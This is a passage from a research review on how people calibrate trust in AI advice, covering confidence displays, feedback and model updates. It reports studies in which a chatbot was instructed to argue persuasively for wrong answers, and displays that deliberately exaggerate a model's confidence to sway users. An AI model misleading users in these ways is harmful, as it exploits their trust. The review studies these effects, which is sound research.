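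*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2022 study in which Barbosa and colleagues added confidence scores, in the form of class probabilities, to a model's answers about animals in pictures. The scores did not significantly improve how well people's trust matched the model's performance, and sometimes made people more sceptical.

#### Three levels of detail compared

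Behzad and colleagues tested an overall figure, a confidence score and a statement about similar cases in one experiment with 272 people recruited online. One group predicted incomes without help, and four groups saw the random forest's prediction with different information beside it. For the fourth group, the decision tree sorted similar people together, and the screen showed how often the forest was right for those people, as in "AI Accuracy for similar individuals: 82.5%".

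After 10 practice cases, participants judged 40 more and learned after each whether they had been right. The forest was wrong on 8 of the 40. The experimenters chose these 8 so that the confidence and the similar-case figure were below 80% on four, a useful warning, and above 80% on the other four, which was misleading. The last three columns compare participants' odds of giving the forest's answer with the odds for people who saw only the prediction.

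| Shown beside the prediction | Correct | Forest right | Forest wrong, with a warning | Forest wrong, misleading figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall accuracy of 80% | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Confidence in this prediction | 82.5% | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| Accuracy on similar people, and overall | 81.5% | 2.2 | 0.6 | 1.9 |

People without the forest got 78.0%. The overall figure increased agreement by about the same amount whether the forest was right or wrong, as one would expect from information that is the same for every case. The increase was statistically significant only when the forest was right. The two case-by-case figures made people follow the forest more when it was right, and less when it was wrong and the figure signalled a possible error. But they also made people more likely to accept the forest's errors when the figure was misleading, and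 over all 8 errors these two effects roughly cancelled out.

The paper's summary is more favourable than these results. According to the summary, any information about performance improves scores, but the overall figure had no significant effect. The summary also describes the similar-case figure as slightly better than confidence for trust calibration, although the two did not differ significantly and the confidence group had the higher score. By a rough calculation, the confidence group's advantage of 3.5 points over people who saw only the prediction is just large enough to be significant, but the similar-case group's 2.5 points is not. Always copying the forest would have given a score of 80%, which the best group beat by one case in 40.

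Participants saw the similar-case figure, "82.5%", without a description of the cases where the AI failed. They did not learn which features made people similar, so they could not have applied the figure to a new case by themselves. They were also no more likely than the other groups to feel that they understood how the AI worked.

#### Telling people how to weight the prediction

If people have trouble turning a score into a decision, a designer could tell them how much weight to give the prediction. *Improving AI-Supported Decision-Making using Calibration Techniques*, a 2026 doctoral thesis from the University of Bath, tested this. It distinguishes calibration across all decisions from case-by-case calibration, which means using advice more where the algorithm is better than the person and less where it is worse. Three interventions using different types of feedback improved neither calibration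 nor performance. The thesis then used simulations to compare rules for weighting advice and gave some to participants. Two rules improved case-by-case calibration but not performance.

People can learn to weight a model better without making noticeably better predictions. The doctor in the lens-model example who uses cues *a* and *c* has a typical error of 0.569 at her best weight on the model, which is 61%. If she simply averages her prediction with the model's, her typical error is 0.573. Guidance that moved her from 50% to 61% would clearly improve her weighting, but the improvement in her predictions would be too small to detect. Better weighting produces large gains mainly for people who start far from the best weight. At 30% on the model, for example, her typical error would be 0.603.

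### Weights and errors in the same experiment

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested confidence scores and explanations of individual predictions. According to Nizri and colleagues' summary, the confidence scores helped people match their trust to the model's performance, but the explanations had no noticeable effect on this. Fregosi and colleagues add that people trusted predictions more when confidence was above 80% and became sceptical when it was below 60%. Better-matched trust was not enough to improve decisions, which also depended on whether people knew things that could make up for the model's errors.

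Ahn and colleagues (2024) combined the two lines of research by studying both model interpretability and outcome feedback. According to Behzad and colleagues, both had modest effects on performance. Outcome feedback reliably increased trust, but interpretability did not. This favours outcome feedback if the aim is to increase trust, which is a poor aim when the model may be wrong.

Both studies favour teaching users where a model errs over teaching them its weights, but neither settles the question. On a yes-or-no question, a user who doubts a prediction has only one alternative. When the model predicts a price or the severity of an illness, as in the three-cue example, a confidence score does not show which way to adjust, so a user might need the weights as well.

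### Changing the display instead of training the user

Some researchers would adjust the prediction shown to users instead of training them. *Decision-aid or Controller?* (2023) describes a loan manager who gives too little weight to high probabilities. He halves the log odds of the prediction he sees, so he treats a true repayment chance of 80% as if it were 67%. If the algorithm doubles the log odds first, it shows 94%, and the manager acts as if the chance were 80%.

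Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out such a distortion from data. They collected thousands of judgements in four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, spotting sarcasm and estimating incomes. People changed their response after seeing advice only about half the time. The experimenters trained small neural networks to predict when people would respond and by how much, then used them to find the most helpful version of the formula

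$$\text{shown log odds}=\alpha\,|A|+\beta,$$

where $|A|$ is the log odds that the advice gives to its own answer. A positive β sets a minimum confidence. With α and β both equal to 1, advice that is 51% sure appears as 74% and advice that is 80% sure appears as 92%. The recommended answer never changes.

They then recruited 50 new people for each task and randomly gave them the original or the exaggerated advice. Exaggeration increased final accuracy in nearly all the tasks. When they repeated two tasks in the UK, exaggeration added 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 for cities.

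The advice was more accurate than the participants, so almost anything that made people follow it more would have helped. In the first round of data, people alone were right on 64% of paintings and 70% of incomes. The advice in the later experiments was right on 90% of paintings and 78% of incomes. If people's errors were unrelated to errors in the advice, every 100 extra switches to the advice would add about 67 correct answers for paintings, but only about 20 for incomes. This fits the finding that exaggeration helped more in tasks with more accurate advice. The same display would do harm if the model were less accurate than its users.

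Vodrahalli and colleagues say that their method can mislead users and is not currently suitable for practical use. They did not test experts or show participants the correct answers. People who saw the answers might discover that a stated confidence of 92% means 80% and start discounting it. Exaggerating the model's confidence could also raise people's confidence in themselves through confidence alignment, the subject of *As Confidence Aligns* (2025).

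#### Correcting for how probabilities feel

Nizri and colleagues based their distortion on prospect theory, an account of choice under risk by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. It describes how heavily people weight a stated probability *p* with the function

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}.$$

With γ = 0.71, the value the experimenters took from an international survey, a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% feels like 17%. To correct for this, they applied an approximate inverse of the function before showing each number, which turns 80% into 94% and 10% into 5%. The exact inverse would turn 80% into 91%, so the approximation overcorrects somewhat at high probabilities.

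In a test of the prospect-theory correction, 150 people decided whether to cancel an outdoor activity because of a rain forecast, and 175 decided whether to approve loans. Each person judged 20 cases and saw every outcome. Ordinary calibration cut the expected calibration error of the rain forecasts from 0.089 to 0.008, but in both tasks it barely changed how closely people's decisions followed the predictions. Adding the correction after calibration made decisions follow the predictions significantly more closely than calibration alone. Trust ratings were similar across these displays.

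These results measure agreement with the predictions, not accuracy. The loan participants earned bonuses for good decisions, which could have shown whether the correction helped them, but the paper reports only the overall average, 31 cents. Calibration could still be useful, because an error of 9 points may be too small to affect answers on a five-point scale.

#### Fitting the model's confidence to the user's

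A different kind of change takes account of users' own opinions. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) proved in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* that a perfectly calibrated score can prevent a sensible user from making the best decisions. In the invented example below, a doctor should intervene whenever the chance of disease is above 50%. Each cell gives the true chance of disease, and the four combinations are equally common.

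| | Doctor thinks disease unlikely | Doctor thinks disease likely | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model shows 40% | 10% | 70% | 40% |
| Model shows 60% | 80% | 40% | 60% |

The model is perfectly calibrated, and disease is more common when the doctor thinks it likely (55%) than when she doesn't (45%). But when the doctor and the model both rate disease as likely, the true chance is only 40%, perhaps because something in the image misleads them both. The best policy is therefore to intervene only when they disagree. No sensible doctor would follow this policy, because if she intervenes when she thinks disease likely and the model shows 40%, she will certainly intervene when she is equally sure and the model shows 60%.

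Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a model's confidence aligned with the user's when higher confidence from either never goes with a lower true chance. One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, here calibrating the model separately for each level of the user's confidence. The display would then show 10%, 70%, 80% and 40% in the four cells, and the doctor could simply follow it. Unlike an exaggerated display, this one shows the true chances, but the doctor has to state her own confidence before she sees it.

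In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025) tested this with 703 people in a card game. In each of 24 rounds, participants saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed whether a card drawn from the pile was red or black. They then saw a perfectly calibrated AI's probability and could change their guess. The experimenters controlled alignment by biasing which cards participants saw. The largest violation of alignment was 20 percentage points in the worst-aligned group, and 6 and 10 points in two better-aligned groups.

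People whose first guess was not the best one ended up with the best guess at least 15 percentage points more often in the better-aligned groups. But these groups had also seen different cards, so alignment was not the only difference between them. A fourth group provides a cleaner test because its cards were chosen in the same way as the worst-aligned group's, but with the AI's probabilities adjusted by multicalibration. The adjustment reduced the largest violation from 20 points to 12 and increased the rate of best guesses by about 2 points. The evidence for this increase was strong when people had started with the best guess, but weak otherwise.

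Alignment may also make a model easier to learn about. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) uses a mathematical analysis and data from two earlier studies to show that a learner who assumes alignment can find a good policy with fewer serious mistakes, even if the alignment is imperfect. Changing the display could therefore make training easier rather than replace it.

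### When the model changes

Retraining a model can make a rule about when to overrule it out of date, just as it made the doctor's correction harmful in the three-cue example. In the invented example below, 20% of images are blurred. A doctor has learned to judge those herself, and is right on 85% of them, and to accept the model's answer on clear images.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
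| Right on blurred images | 75% | 97% |
| Right on clear images | 95% | 92% |
| Right overall, without the doctor | 91% | 93% |
| Right overall, with the doctor's old rule | 93% | 90.6% |

The new model is better than the old one, but the doctor's results get worse after the update. She still follows her rule of overruling the model on blurred images and accepting its answers on clear ones, but the new model is more accurate than she is on blurred images and makes new mistakes on clear ones. Without the rule, she would have benefited from the update.

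In a second 2019 paper, Bansal and colleagues showed that updates that make an AI more accurate can worsen how well a person and the AI perform together. They measured an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. At a compatibility of 0.97, the new model gets 3 in 100 of those cases wrong, though users could previously rely on the AI for them. Developers can train the new model with an extra penalty for such errors, but this usually makes it somewhat less accurate overall.

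Some kinds of error information are more likely than others to remain useful after a model is updated. An update can invalidate a description such as "unreliable on blurred images" or the lesson of a worked example. A rule such as "look again when confidence is below 80%" can remain useful, provided the developers recalibrate the new model's scores. General habits of checking, like those of Bahner's participants, do not depend on a particular model, but they take time on every case.

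Before releasing an update, developers can find out which lessons about the model's errors no longer hold. They already have test cases with known answers, so they can run the new model on them and compare its error table with the old one, as long as the new model was not trained on those cases. Mozannar's algorithm could use the same cases to choose new teaching examples, since people's own answers to them stay the same when the model changes.

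## Experiments on learning a model's reliability from outcomes

Somebody has to test a model before users can be told its error rate or how it fails, and many users are told neither. They see a prediction, decide what to do with it, and sometimes find out later whether it was right. Several experiments have tested what people learn about a model this way.

### Learning what a confidence display means

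Li and Steyvers recruited 200 people online and did not tell them how accurate an AI was or what its confidence scores meant. On each of 50 trials, the participant watched coloured dots move for a second, then saw which colour the AI had judged more common and its confidence to the nearest 10%. The participant said whether the AI was right and immediately found out. The screen always contained equal numbers of each colour, so watching the dots could not help. The AI was right on half the trials, so someone who always believed it or always doubted it would be right only half the time.

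The experimenters randomly assigned each participant to one of four AIs. The table gives the chance that each AI was right at four levels of displayed confidence, calculated from the distributions that generated the scores.

| Confidence shown | Standard AI | Overconfident AI | Underconfident AI | Reversed AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 100% |
| 40% | 4% | 0% | 99% | 96% |
| 60% | 96% | 1% | 100% | 4% |
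| 80% | 100% | 95% | 100% | 0% |

Even the "standard" AI, whose confidence was not biased in either direction, was not calibrated. It was right on 96% of the cases where it showed 60% confidence. Participants could do very well with each AI by finding a single confidence cut-off, such as believing the overconfident AI only when it showed at least 80%. Someone who knew the distributions would have been right on 97% of trials.

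| Participants' accuracy | Standard AI | Overconfident AI | Underconfident AI | Reversed AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 10 trials | 62% | 55% | 62% | 42% |
| Last 10 trials | 86% | 87% | 88% | 69% |
| People who did not learn | under 15% | under 15% | under 15% | 44% |

People learned to discount the overconfident AI within 50 trials, or about nine minutes. At first they believed 62% of its wrong answers. By the end they believed 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones, so they had not simply become more sceptical of everything it said.

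People found the reversed AI much harder to learn. They began by trusting high confidence, so at first they did worse than chance. Li and Steyvers counted anyone who was right on no more than 60% of the last 20 trials as a non-learner. Someone who guessed throughout would score above 60% by luck about 13% of the time, so the true share of non-learners may have been closer to half. On average, the non-learners had stopped responding to the confidence score by the end, but had not learned to read it in reverse.

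Few models have reversed confidence across all cases. The reversal could occur within one type of case, for instance if a model has learned a false shortcut and is most confident where the shortcut applies. These results suggest that many users would not notice the reversal on their own.

The task was easier than ordinary work because confidence was the only useful cue, it separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, and participants saw the correct answer immediately. They also had no judgement of their own about the dots to weigh against the AI's. A more typical overconfident model might be right in 80% of the cases where it shows 90% confidence. Even someone who kept an exact tally would need about 85 such cases to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

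### A rule for updating trust

To describe how people learned, Li and Steyvers combined the linear-in-log-odds curve with the Rescorla–Wagner rule, a 1972 account of learning by conditioning. If the AI shows confidence $c$, the person believes it has a chance $v$ of being right, where

$$\text{logit}(v)=b+w\,\text{logit}(c).$$

The intercept $b$ is baseline trust and the slope $w$ is sensitivity to the display. Let $g$ be 1 if the AI turns out to be right and 0 if it is wrong. The prediction error is $\delta=g-v$, and the person then changes both numbers:

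$$b\leftarrow b+\alpha_b\,\delta,\qquad w\leftarrow w+\alpha_w\,\delta\,\text{logit}(c).$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ set the size of each change. Each can differ between right and wrong answers, so the rule has four learning rates for each person, along with two starting values.

Suppose someone starts with a baseline trust of 0.6 and a sensitivity of 0.7, close to the averages that Li and Steyvers estimated. The AI shows 60% confidence in an answer that turns out to be wrong. The learning rates are 0.46 for trust and 0.05 for sensitivity, the averages for wrong answers from the overconfident AI.

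1. The log odds of 60% are 0.405, so the log odds of the person's belief are 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.405 = 0.88. The person therefore gives the AI a 71% chance of being right.
2. The AI is wrong, so the prediction error is 0 − 0.71 = −0.71.
3. Baseline trust becomes 0.6 − 0.46 × 0.71 = 0.27.
4. Sensitivity becomes 0.7 − 0.05 × 0.71 × 0.405 = 0.69.
5. The next time the AI shows 60%, the log odds are 0.27 + 0.69 × 0.405 = 0.55, so the person gives it a 63% chance.

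A single mistake has lowered the person's belief by about 8 percentage points. The mistake has also lowered their belief at other confidence levels, because baseline trust affects them all. A mistake at a displayed confidence below 50% would have raised sensitivity, because the log odds there are negative, and the person would have learned that low confidence is a warning.

The fitted rule matched 75% of participants' decisions. In the overconfident group, average baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while sensitivity rose from about 0.5 to nearly 3. These averages imply that people at first thought the AI more likely right than wrong whenever it showed more than about 25% confidence. By the end, this cut-off had risen to about 66%, still below the best cut-off of about 75%. Their sensitivity also remained below the correct value of 8 implied by the distributions.

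Li and Steyvers found that people who learned to read the reversed display had much higher learning rates for sensitivity than people who did not. The experimenters estimated these rates from the same answers they used to decide who had learned, so the rates describe the difference between the groups more than they explain it.

The rule may also work less well when people use several models together. It predicts an effect called blocking. Suppose people learn that one algorithm reliably reduces traffic in a city, and then see traffic fall by the same amount when it runs together with a second algorithm. They expected this result, so there is no prediction error and they should not learn to trust the second algorithm. *Misplaced Trust* (2016) reports that repeated attempts to produce blocking with traffic algorithms all failed. Someone who consults two models may therefore credit both for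 successes that only one produced.

### Why an error costs more trust than a success earns

Yang, Wickens and Hölttä‐Otto (2016) found in *How users adjust trust in automation* that a decision aid's bad advice lowered people's trust more than its good advice raised it. An unbiased learner would do the same with a good aid, so this difference need not reflect a bias against machines.

The simplest version of the learning rule has one belief, $v$, which changes by $\alpha(g-v)$ after each outcome. An error lowers it by $\alpha v$ and a success raises it by $\alpha(1-v)$. Someone who believes an aid is right 80% of the time therefore loses four times as much trust after an error as they gain after a success. If the aid really is right 80% of the time, successes are also four times as common as errors, so the changes cancel out and the belief stays at 80% on average.

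A higher learning rate after errors would also be a bias. If the rate were twice as high, people's belief *v* about how often an aid is right would settle where 0.8(1 − *v*) = 2 × 0.2*v*, which is 67% for an aid that is right 80% of the time. To tell this apart from unbiased learning, an experimenter has to know what people expected before each outcome, or see where their trust settles after many cases.

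Two other results from Yang and colleagues are harder to explain as learning about accuracy. Good advice raised trust less when people were more capable of doing the task themselves, and bad advice lowered it less when the final outcome was not harmed. If a doctor overrules a model's mistake and the patient does well, the mistake is just as informative about the model as one she missed. If she discounts it because no harm resulted, she will overestimate how often the model is right. Her reaction makes more sense if her trust reflects how useful the model is to her. A model whose errors she always catches does little harm while she supervises it, but she would be unwise to rely on the same level of trust when deciding whether it can work without her.

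### Advice that comes with an argument

A chatbot can give reasons for its answer and reply to objections. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on whether people learn how reliable such an adviser is. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and could change their answers. In the first three experiments, the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the experimenters instructed to argue for an assigned answer.

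During the first four conversations, a helpful adviser always argued for the right answer and an unhelpful one always argued for the wrong answer. The first experiment also included an adviser that was right half the time. In the fifth conversation, the adviser disagreed with the participant's original answer, and the experimenters recorded whether the participant switched. Some participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, and others never did.

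| Final question | Correct answers shown | Followed the helpful adviser | Followed the unhelpful adviser | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% | Yes |
| One the participant was unsure about (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% | No |
| One the participant was sure about and had right (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% | Yes |
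| One the participant was sure about and had right (experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% | No |

The third experiment provides the best evidence that seeing the correct answers caused the difference, because the experimenters randomly assigned who saw them. The effect of the adviser's record was significantly larger when people saw the answers. The apparent preference for the unhelpful adviser among people who didn't see the answers (48% against 38%) could easily be due to chance.

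These results rest on only one decision per participant, made after seeing at most four outcomes. The third experiment had 420 participants, but it split them into eight groups of between 39 and 61. Four outcomes are enough to distinguish very good advisers from very bad ones. Someone who starts with no expectation should put the chance that an adviser will be right next time at 5 in 6 if it has been right all four times, and at 1 in 6 if it has been wrong all four times. Smaller differences are much harder to detect. In the first experiment, the half-right adviser's success on the final question (80%) did not differ significantly from that of either other adviser.

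In the third experiment, the adviser was always wrong on the final question, and 67% of the people who had learned to trust the helpful adviser gave up a correct answer. Only 38% did so if they had never seen that it was helpful. By a rough calculation, this gap is too large to be due to chance. Switching did not show good judgement about the final question, but following an adviser with a perfect record was still a reasonable policy, especially since 45% of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. People had learned the adviser's average reliability from the outcomes, but that was not enough to identify this particular argument as false.

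On questions with two possible answers, an adviser that is always wrong is as useful as one that is always right, if people do the opposite of what it recommends. In the first experiment, 61% of people still followed such an adviser after seeing it fail four times. They had little confidence in their answers to the final question. As with the reversed confidence display, many people did not learn to use a source that was consistently wrong.

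#### What people can learn without the answers

People who never see outcomes can still notice how often an adviser contradicts what they know. Suppose someone is right on 80% of the questions she feels sure about. A perfect adviser will agree with her on 80% of them, and an always-wrong one on 20%. Jones and colleagues removed this clue by choosing the first four questions so that each participant was sure of all four answers but wrong on two. Both advisers therefore agreed with the participant exactly twice. In two earlier studies they cite, Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) and Pescetelli and Yeung (2021), people learned an adviser's quality without feedback. The new results therefore apply best to topics on which people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

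During the first four conversations of the second experiment, when the adviser disagreed with participants, the unhelpful one changed their minds 53% of the time and the helpful one 83%. Participants also rated the unhelpful adviser as wrong more often. Even so, they followed both equally on the final question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

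#### How much the conversation matters

The third experiment also tested an adviser that displayed only a one-line answer. On the final question, people who received feedback followed the helpful version 25% of the time and the unhelpful version 6% of the time. Conversation made both the helpful and the unhelpful adviser more persuasive, but there was no significant evidence that it helped people tell them apart.

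In the fourth experiment, the adviser was either GPT-5 or another participant, and everyone saw the correct answers. On the final question, 90% of people followed GPT-5 if it had been right every time and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, which did not differ significantly. People may have given human advisers less credit because the advisers' explanations were poor even when their answers were right.

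Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and people mostly lose it rather than gain it. In the fourth experiment, people adopted the chatbot's answer 83% of the time when it first disagreed with them, which left little room for an increase. When the experimenters allowed for more of the early advice being true, they found that a perfect record had raised the chatbot's success from 74% to 90%. They had not planned this comparison, and the evidence was weaker in another version of it. Early errors still matter when trust starts that high, because users who happen not to see any have no reason to become more careful.

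### Comparing the model's accuracy with one's own

To decide whether to follow a model, users also need to know how often they would be right without it. In *Adapting to the algorithm*, Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022) told students that an algorithm was right 70% of the time and let them learn their own accuracy by practising with the correct answers shown. In their second experiment, 162 students judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. They could press a key to see the algorithm's answer after a one-second delay.

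Working alone, the students were right on about 95% of easy clouds. Those who practised on hard clouds were right on 53% of them. The best policy was therefore to ignore the algorithm on easy clouds and follow it on hard ones. The students partly did this, asking for its answer on about 8% of easy clouds and 30% to 40% of hard ones. Students who had practised on hard clouds asked more often than those who had not, which suggests that experiencing their own failures taught them when they needed help.

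The students still asked the algorithm too rarely. They were right on 61% of hard clouds, when they could have reached 70% by asking every time. Their accuracy was close to the 60% expected of someone who follows the algorithm on 40% of hard clouds and is right on 53% of the rest (0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 53%). Showing them a summary of their accuracy after each block of 80 trials had no overall effect on how often they asked. Liang and colleagues suspect that some students used the summaries to track their own improvement instead of comparing themselves with the algorithm.

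In another experiment, 65 students saw the algorithm's accuracy beside their own after every block. About half also read that they could get 70% of the hard clouds right by using the algorithm for them, which was the best strategy. Those students still asked for its answer on only 56% of hard clouds, against 47% for the others. The difference was not significant, but an experiment this small could have missed a modest benefit.

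Seeing outcomes can even make people more reluctant to follow a good rule. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen gave people a rule that was right 70% of the time. Liang and colleagues point out that people departed from it more when they saw the correct answer after each case. Seeing the rule fail may tempt people to look for a better one. Liang's students had less reason to look, because they could tell which clouds were hard and knew from practice that they were close to guessing on those.

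### Missing feedback and the poor results of people with AI

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 74 studies that compared people working with an AI to people alone and the AI alone. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two. It tended to beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. Whether people saw the AI's confidence or an explanation did not account for the differences between studies.

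Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, coded all 370 results in the meta-analysis to examine whether participants had had a chance to learn. A typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no outcome feedback. Only 10 of the 74 studies showed people the correct answers during the main task, and those 10 studies supplied 98 of the results.

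The next table gives their estimates of synergy, the difference in performance between the person and AI together and the better of the two alone. The estimates are in standard deviations, and a positive number means the combination did better. The brackets contain 95% credible intervals.

| | With outcome feedback | Without outcome feedback | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69) |
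| Results with AI explanations | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.60 (0.00 to 0.94) |

Berger and colleagues estimated each difference from its own distribution, so the differences do not exactly equal the gaps between the columns. Across all studies, the evidence that feedback matters is weak. The Bayes factor was 2.4, so the data were 2.4 times as probable if feedback makes a difference as if it does not. The factor was 21 among results with explanations, which is strong evidence of a difference, and 0.59 among results without them, which slightly favours no difference.

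This pattern fits the lens model, because outcomes are evidence of whether a model's weights are right. A user who repeatedly sees the model rely on staining and get the answer wrong could learn to doubt it in such cases. If so, information about the weights would be much more useful to people who also see the outcomes.

But none of the 74 studies randomly assigned people to receive outcome feedback or not, so the studies that gave feedback may have differed in other ways, such as having easier tasks or AIs whose errors were easier to spot. Berger and colleagues added the original meta-analysis's other variables to their model one at a time, and the direction of the results did not change. With only 10 studies in one of the two groups, such checks can rule out few other explanations. The estimate for explanations combined with feedback is based on 24 results, and its interval includes zero.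 Almost half the results with feedback came from a single study of image classification.

In experiments by Bartlett and McCarley and by Behzad and colleagues, which were not part of the meta-analysis, participants saw the correct answer after every case. They still did worse than the model alone, or at best slightly better. Missing feedback may partly explain the poor average in the meta-analysis, but adding it would probably not be enough.

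Averages over a whole session could hide some learning, since people may do badly at first and well by the end. Only three of the studies with feedback examined how people's use of the AI changed over time. In three studies with suitable data, Berger and colleagues found that people moved towards a more accurate AI only when they had informative signals.

### One reliability or many weights

People had less to learn in these experiments than in older studies of multiple-cue tasks, which found that people learn little from correct answers. This difference explains most of the apparent conflict between the findings. An outcome shows directly whether a model was right, so a user can learn its overall accuracy by counting how often it was right, whereas someone learning cue weights has to separate the effects of several cues.

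Learning where a model makes mistakes is more like the multiple-cue task. The table is for a hypothetical user who keeps a perfect tally of 50 predictions from a model. The model is right on 80% of each type of case, and all types are equally common.

| What the user wants to know | Cases of each type | Standard error of each estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 50 | 6 percentage points |
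| Accuracy on blurred and on clear images | 25 | 8 percentage points |
| Accuracy on each combination of three yes-or-no features | about 6 | 16 percentage points |

After 50 cases, the user has a fair idea of the model's overall accuracy but could easily mistake bad luck for a weakness in one of the eight combinations. People who update their beliefs after each case will do worse than this, because they face the same trade-off between learning quickly and keeping a steady estimate as people who learn cue weights. If a model is right 80% of the time, the simple rule's belief about its accuracy fluctuates with a standard deviation of 9 points at a learning rate of 0.1 and 20 points at a rate of 0.4, however long the person practises.

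Participants in these experiments succeeded only when what they had to learn was simple. Li and Steyvers's participants had to find one cut-off, Jones's had to learn one adviser's record, and Liang's had to compare themselves with an algorithm at two levels of difficulty. Niu and Harvey's forecasters learned how hard forecasting was on average, but not which countries were harder to forecast. These results fit Bansal and colleagues' finding that people learn a model's errors more easily when a simple rule describes them.

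The tasks also differed in noise, so the number of things to learn may not be the whole explanation. Li and Steyvers's display allowed 97% accuracy, whereas the best rule in many of the older tasks was wrong far more often. An experiment could separate the two explanations by keeping a single confidence score but making it a much weaker guide to whether the AI is right. If people still learned quickly, outcome feedback would be a practical way to teach them to read real confidence scores. If they did not, they would need someone else to tally how often the AI was right at each confidence level.

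## Feedback at work: professionals, annotators and missing answers

Nobody can keep such a tally without the true answers. Laboratory participants usually see them within seconds, but at work they often come late, only for some cases, or never.

### What late, selective and missing outcomes teach

Suppose a model predicts that 700 of 1,000 loan applicants will repay and 300 will default. A loan officer follows every prediction, and 630 of the 700 repay. In her records, the model is right 90% of the time. But if 150 of the 300 refused applicants would also have repaid, the model's overall accuracy is only (630 + 150)/1,000 = 78%. She can't discover this from her records, which only include outcomes for approved applicants. Economists call this the selective labels problem.

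The lender's records also give her a biased picture of her own corrections. She never learns whether she was right to refuse someone the model favoured, and the rejected applicants she does lend to may not be typical, because she chose them expecting them to repay. If she lends to 20 of the 300 and 16 repay, she may conclude that the model is wrong about 80% of the people it rejects, when the true figure is 50%. To avoid this bias, she would have to approve some rejected applicants at random. Approving 30 this way would let her estimate the true figure to within about 18 percentage points, but about 15 of them would default.

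Delayed feedback can be misleading because bad outcomes tend to arrive first. Suppose 10 of 100 two-year loans will default, spread evenly over the two years. After one year, five borrowers have defaulted and nobody has finished repaying, so an officer who counts only settled loans sees a 100% default rate. By the time every loan is settled, the developers may have replaced the model.

Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome. If a model predicts that a patient will deteriorate and the doctor's treatment prevents it, the prediction looks like a false alarm. A doctor who learns from such cases may start ignoring good predictions.

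Professionals cannot always find out whether a judgement was correct. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) note in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that most chest conditions have no definitive test. Where a test exists, whether the patient gets it depends on the radiologist's recommendation. Doctors can compare their answers with a colleague's or a model's, but agreement does not reveal mistakes that both make.

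### How radiologists combine their judgement with a model's

Agarwal and colleagues had 227 professional radiologists assess past patients' chest X-rays, with and without an AI's predictions. The true diagnoses were unavailable, so the experimenters counted a condition as present if five chest specialists gave it an average probability above 50%. An AI that detected a condition all five had missed would therefore count as wrong, although the main results held under several other definitions.

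Before starting, the radiologists read about the AI's performance, saw its output for 50 example patients and learned that it used only the X-ray. For some cases, they also saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its predictions moved the radiologists' stated probabilities towards the AI's, narrowing the average gap by 18%, but did not bring those probabilities closer to the specialists' verdict. The clinical history did bring them closer, reducing the average error by 4%. Confident predictions that a condition was absent improved the radiologists' assessments, while uncertain predictions made them worse.

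To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted the rule

$$\text{logit}(\text{final})=b\times\text{AI's evidence}+d\times\text{logit}(\text{radiologist alone}).$$

The AI's evidence is the logarithm of how many times more likely its prediction is when the condition is present than when it is absent. The best-fitting version had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, so radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of the weight that independent evidence should get. They also treated its evidence as independent, although they and the AI had judged the same X-ray.

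Ignoring the overlap between the AI's evidence and one's own can make a judgement worse, while giving the AI too little weight would only waste some of its benefit. Suppose 20% of patients have a condition. A radiologist sees a shadow on a patient's X-ray, and the AI usually gives patients with such a shadow a 60% chance of having the condition. If the AI gives this patient only 40%, the radiologist should lower her probability, even though 40% is higher than the overall rate.

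Agarwal and colleagues estimate that treating the evidence as independent leads in the wrong direction in 22.5% of assessments. The table shows how the AI's predictions affected the radiologists' average error.

| If radiologists treat the AI's evidence as independent, they | Share of assessments | Change in average error |
|---|---|---|
| Adjust the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −9.5 points |
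| Adjust the right way, but perhaps too far | 52.4% | +3.2 points |
| Adjust the wrong way | 22.5% | +4.2 points |

The gains and losses almost cancel, which is why the average showed no benefit.

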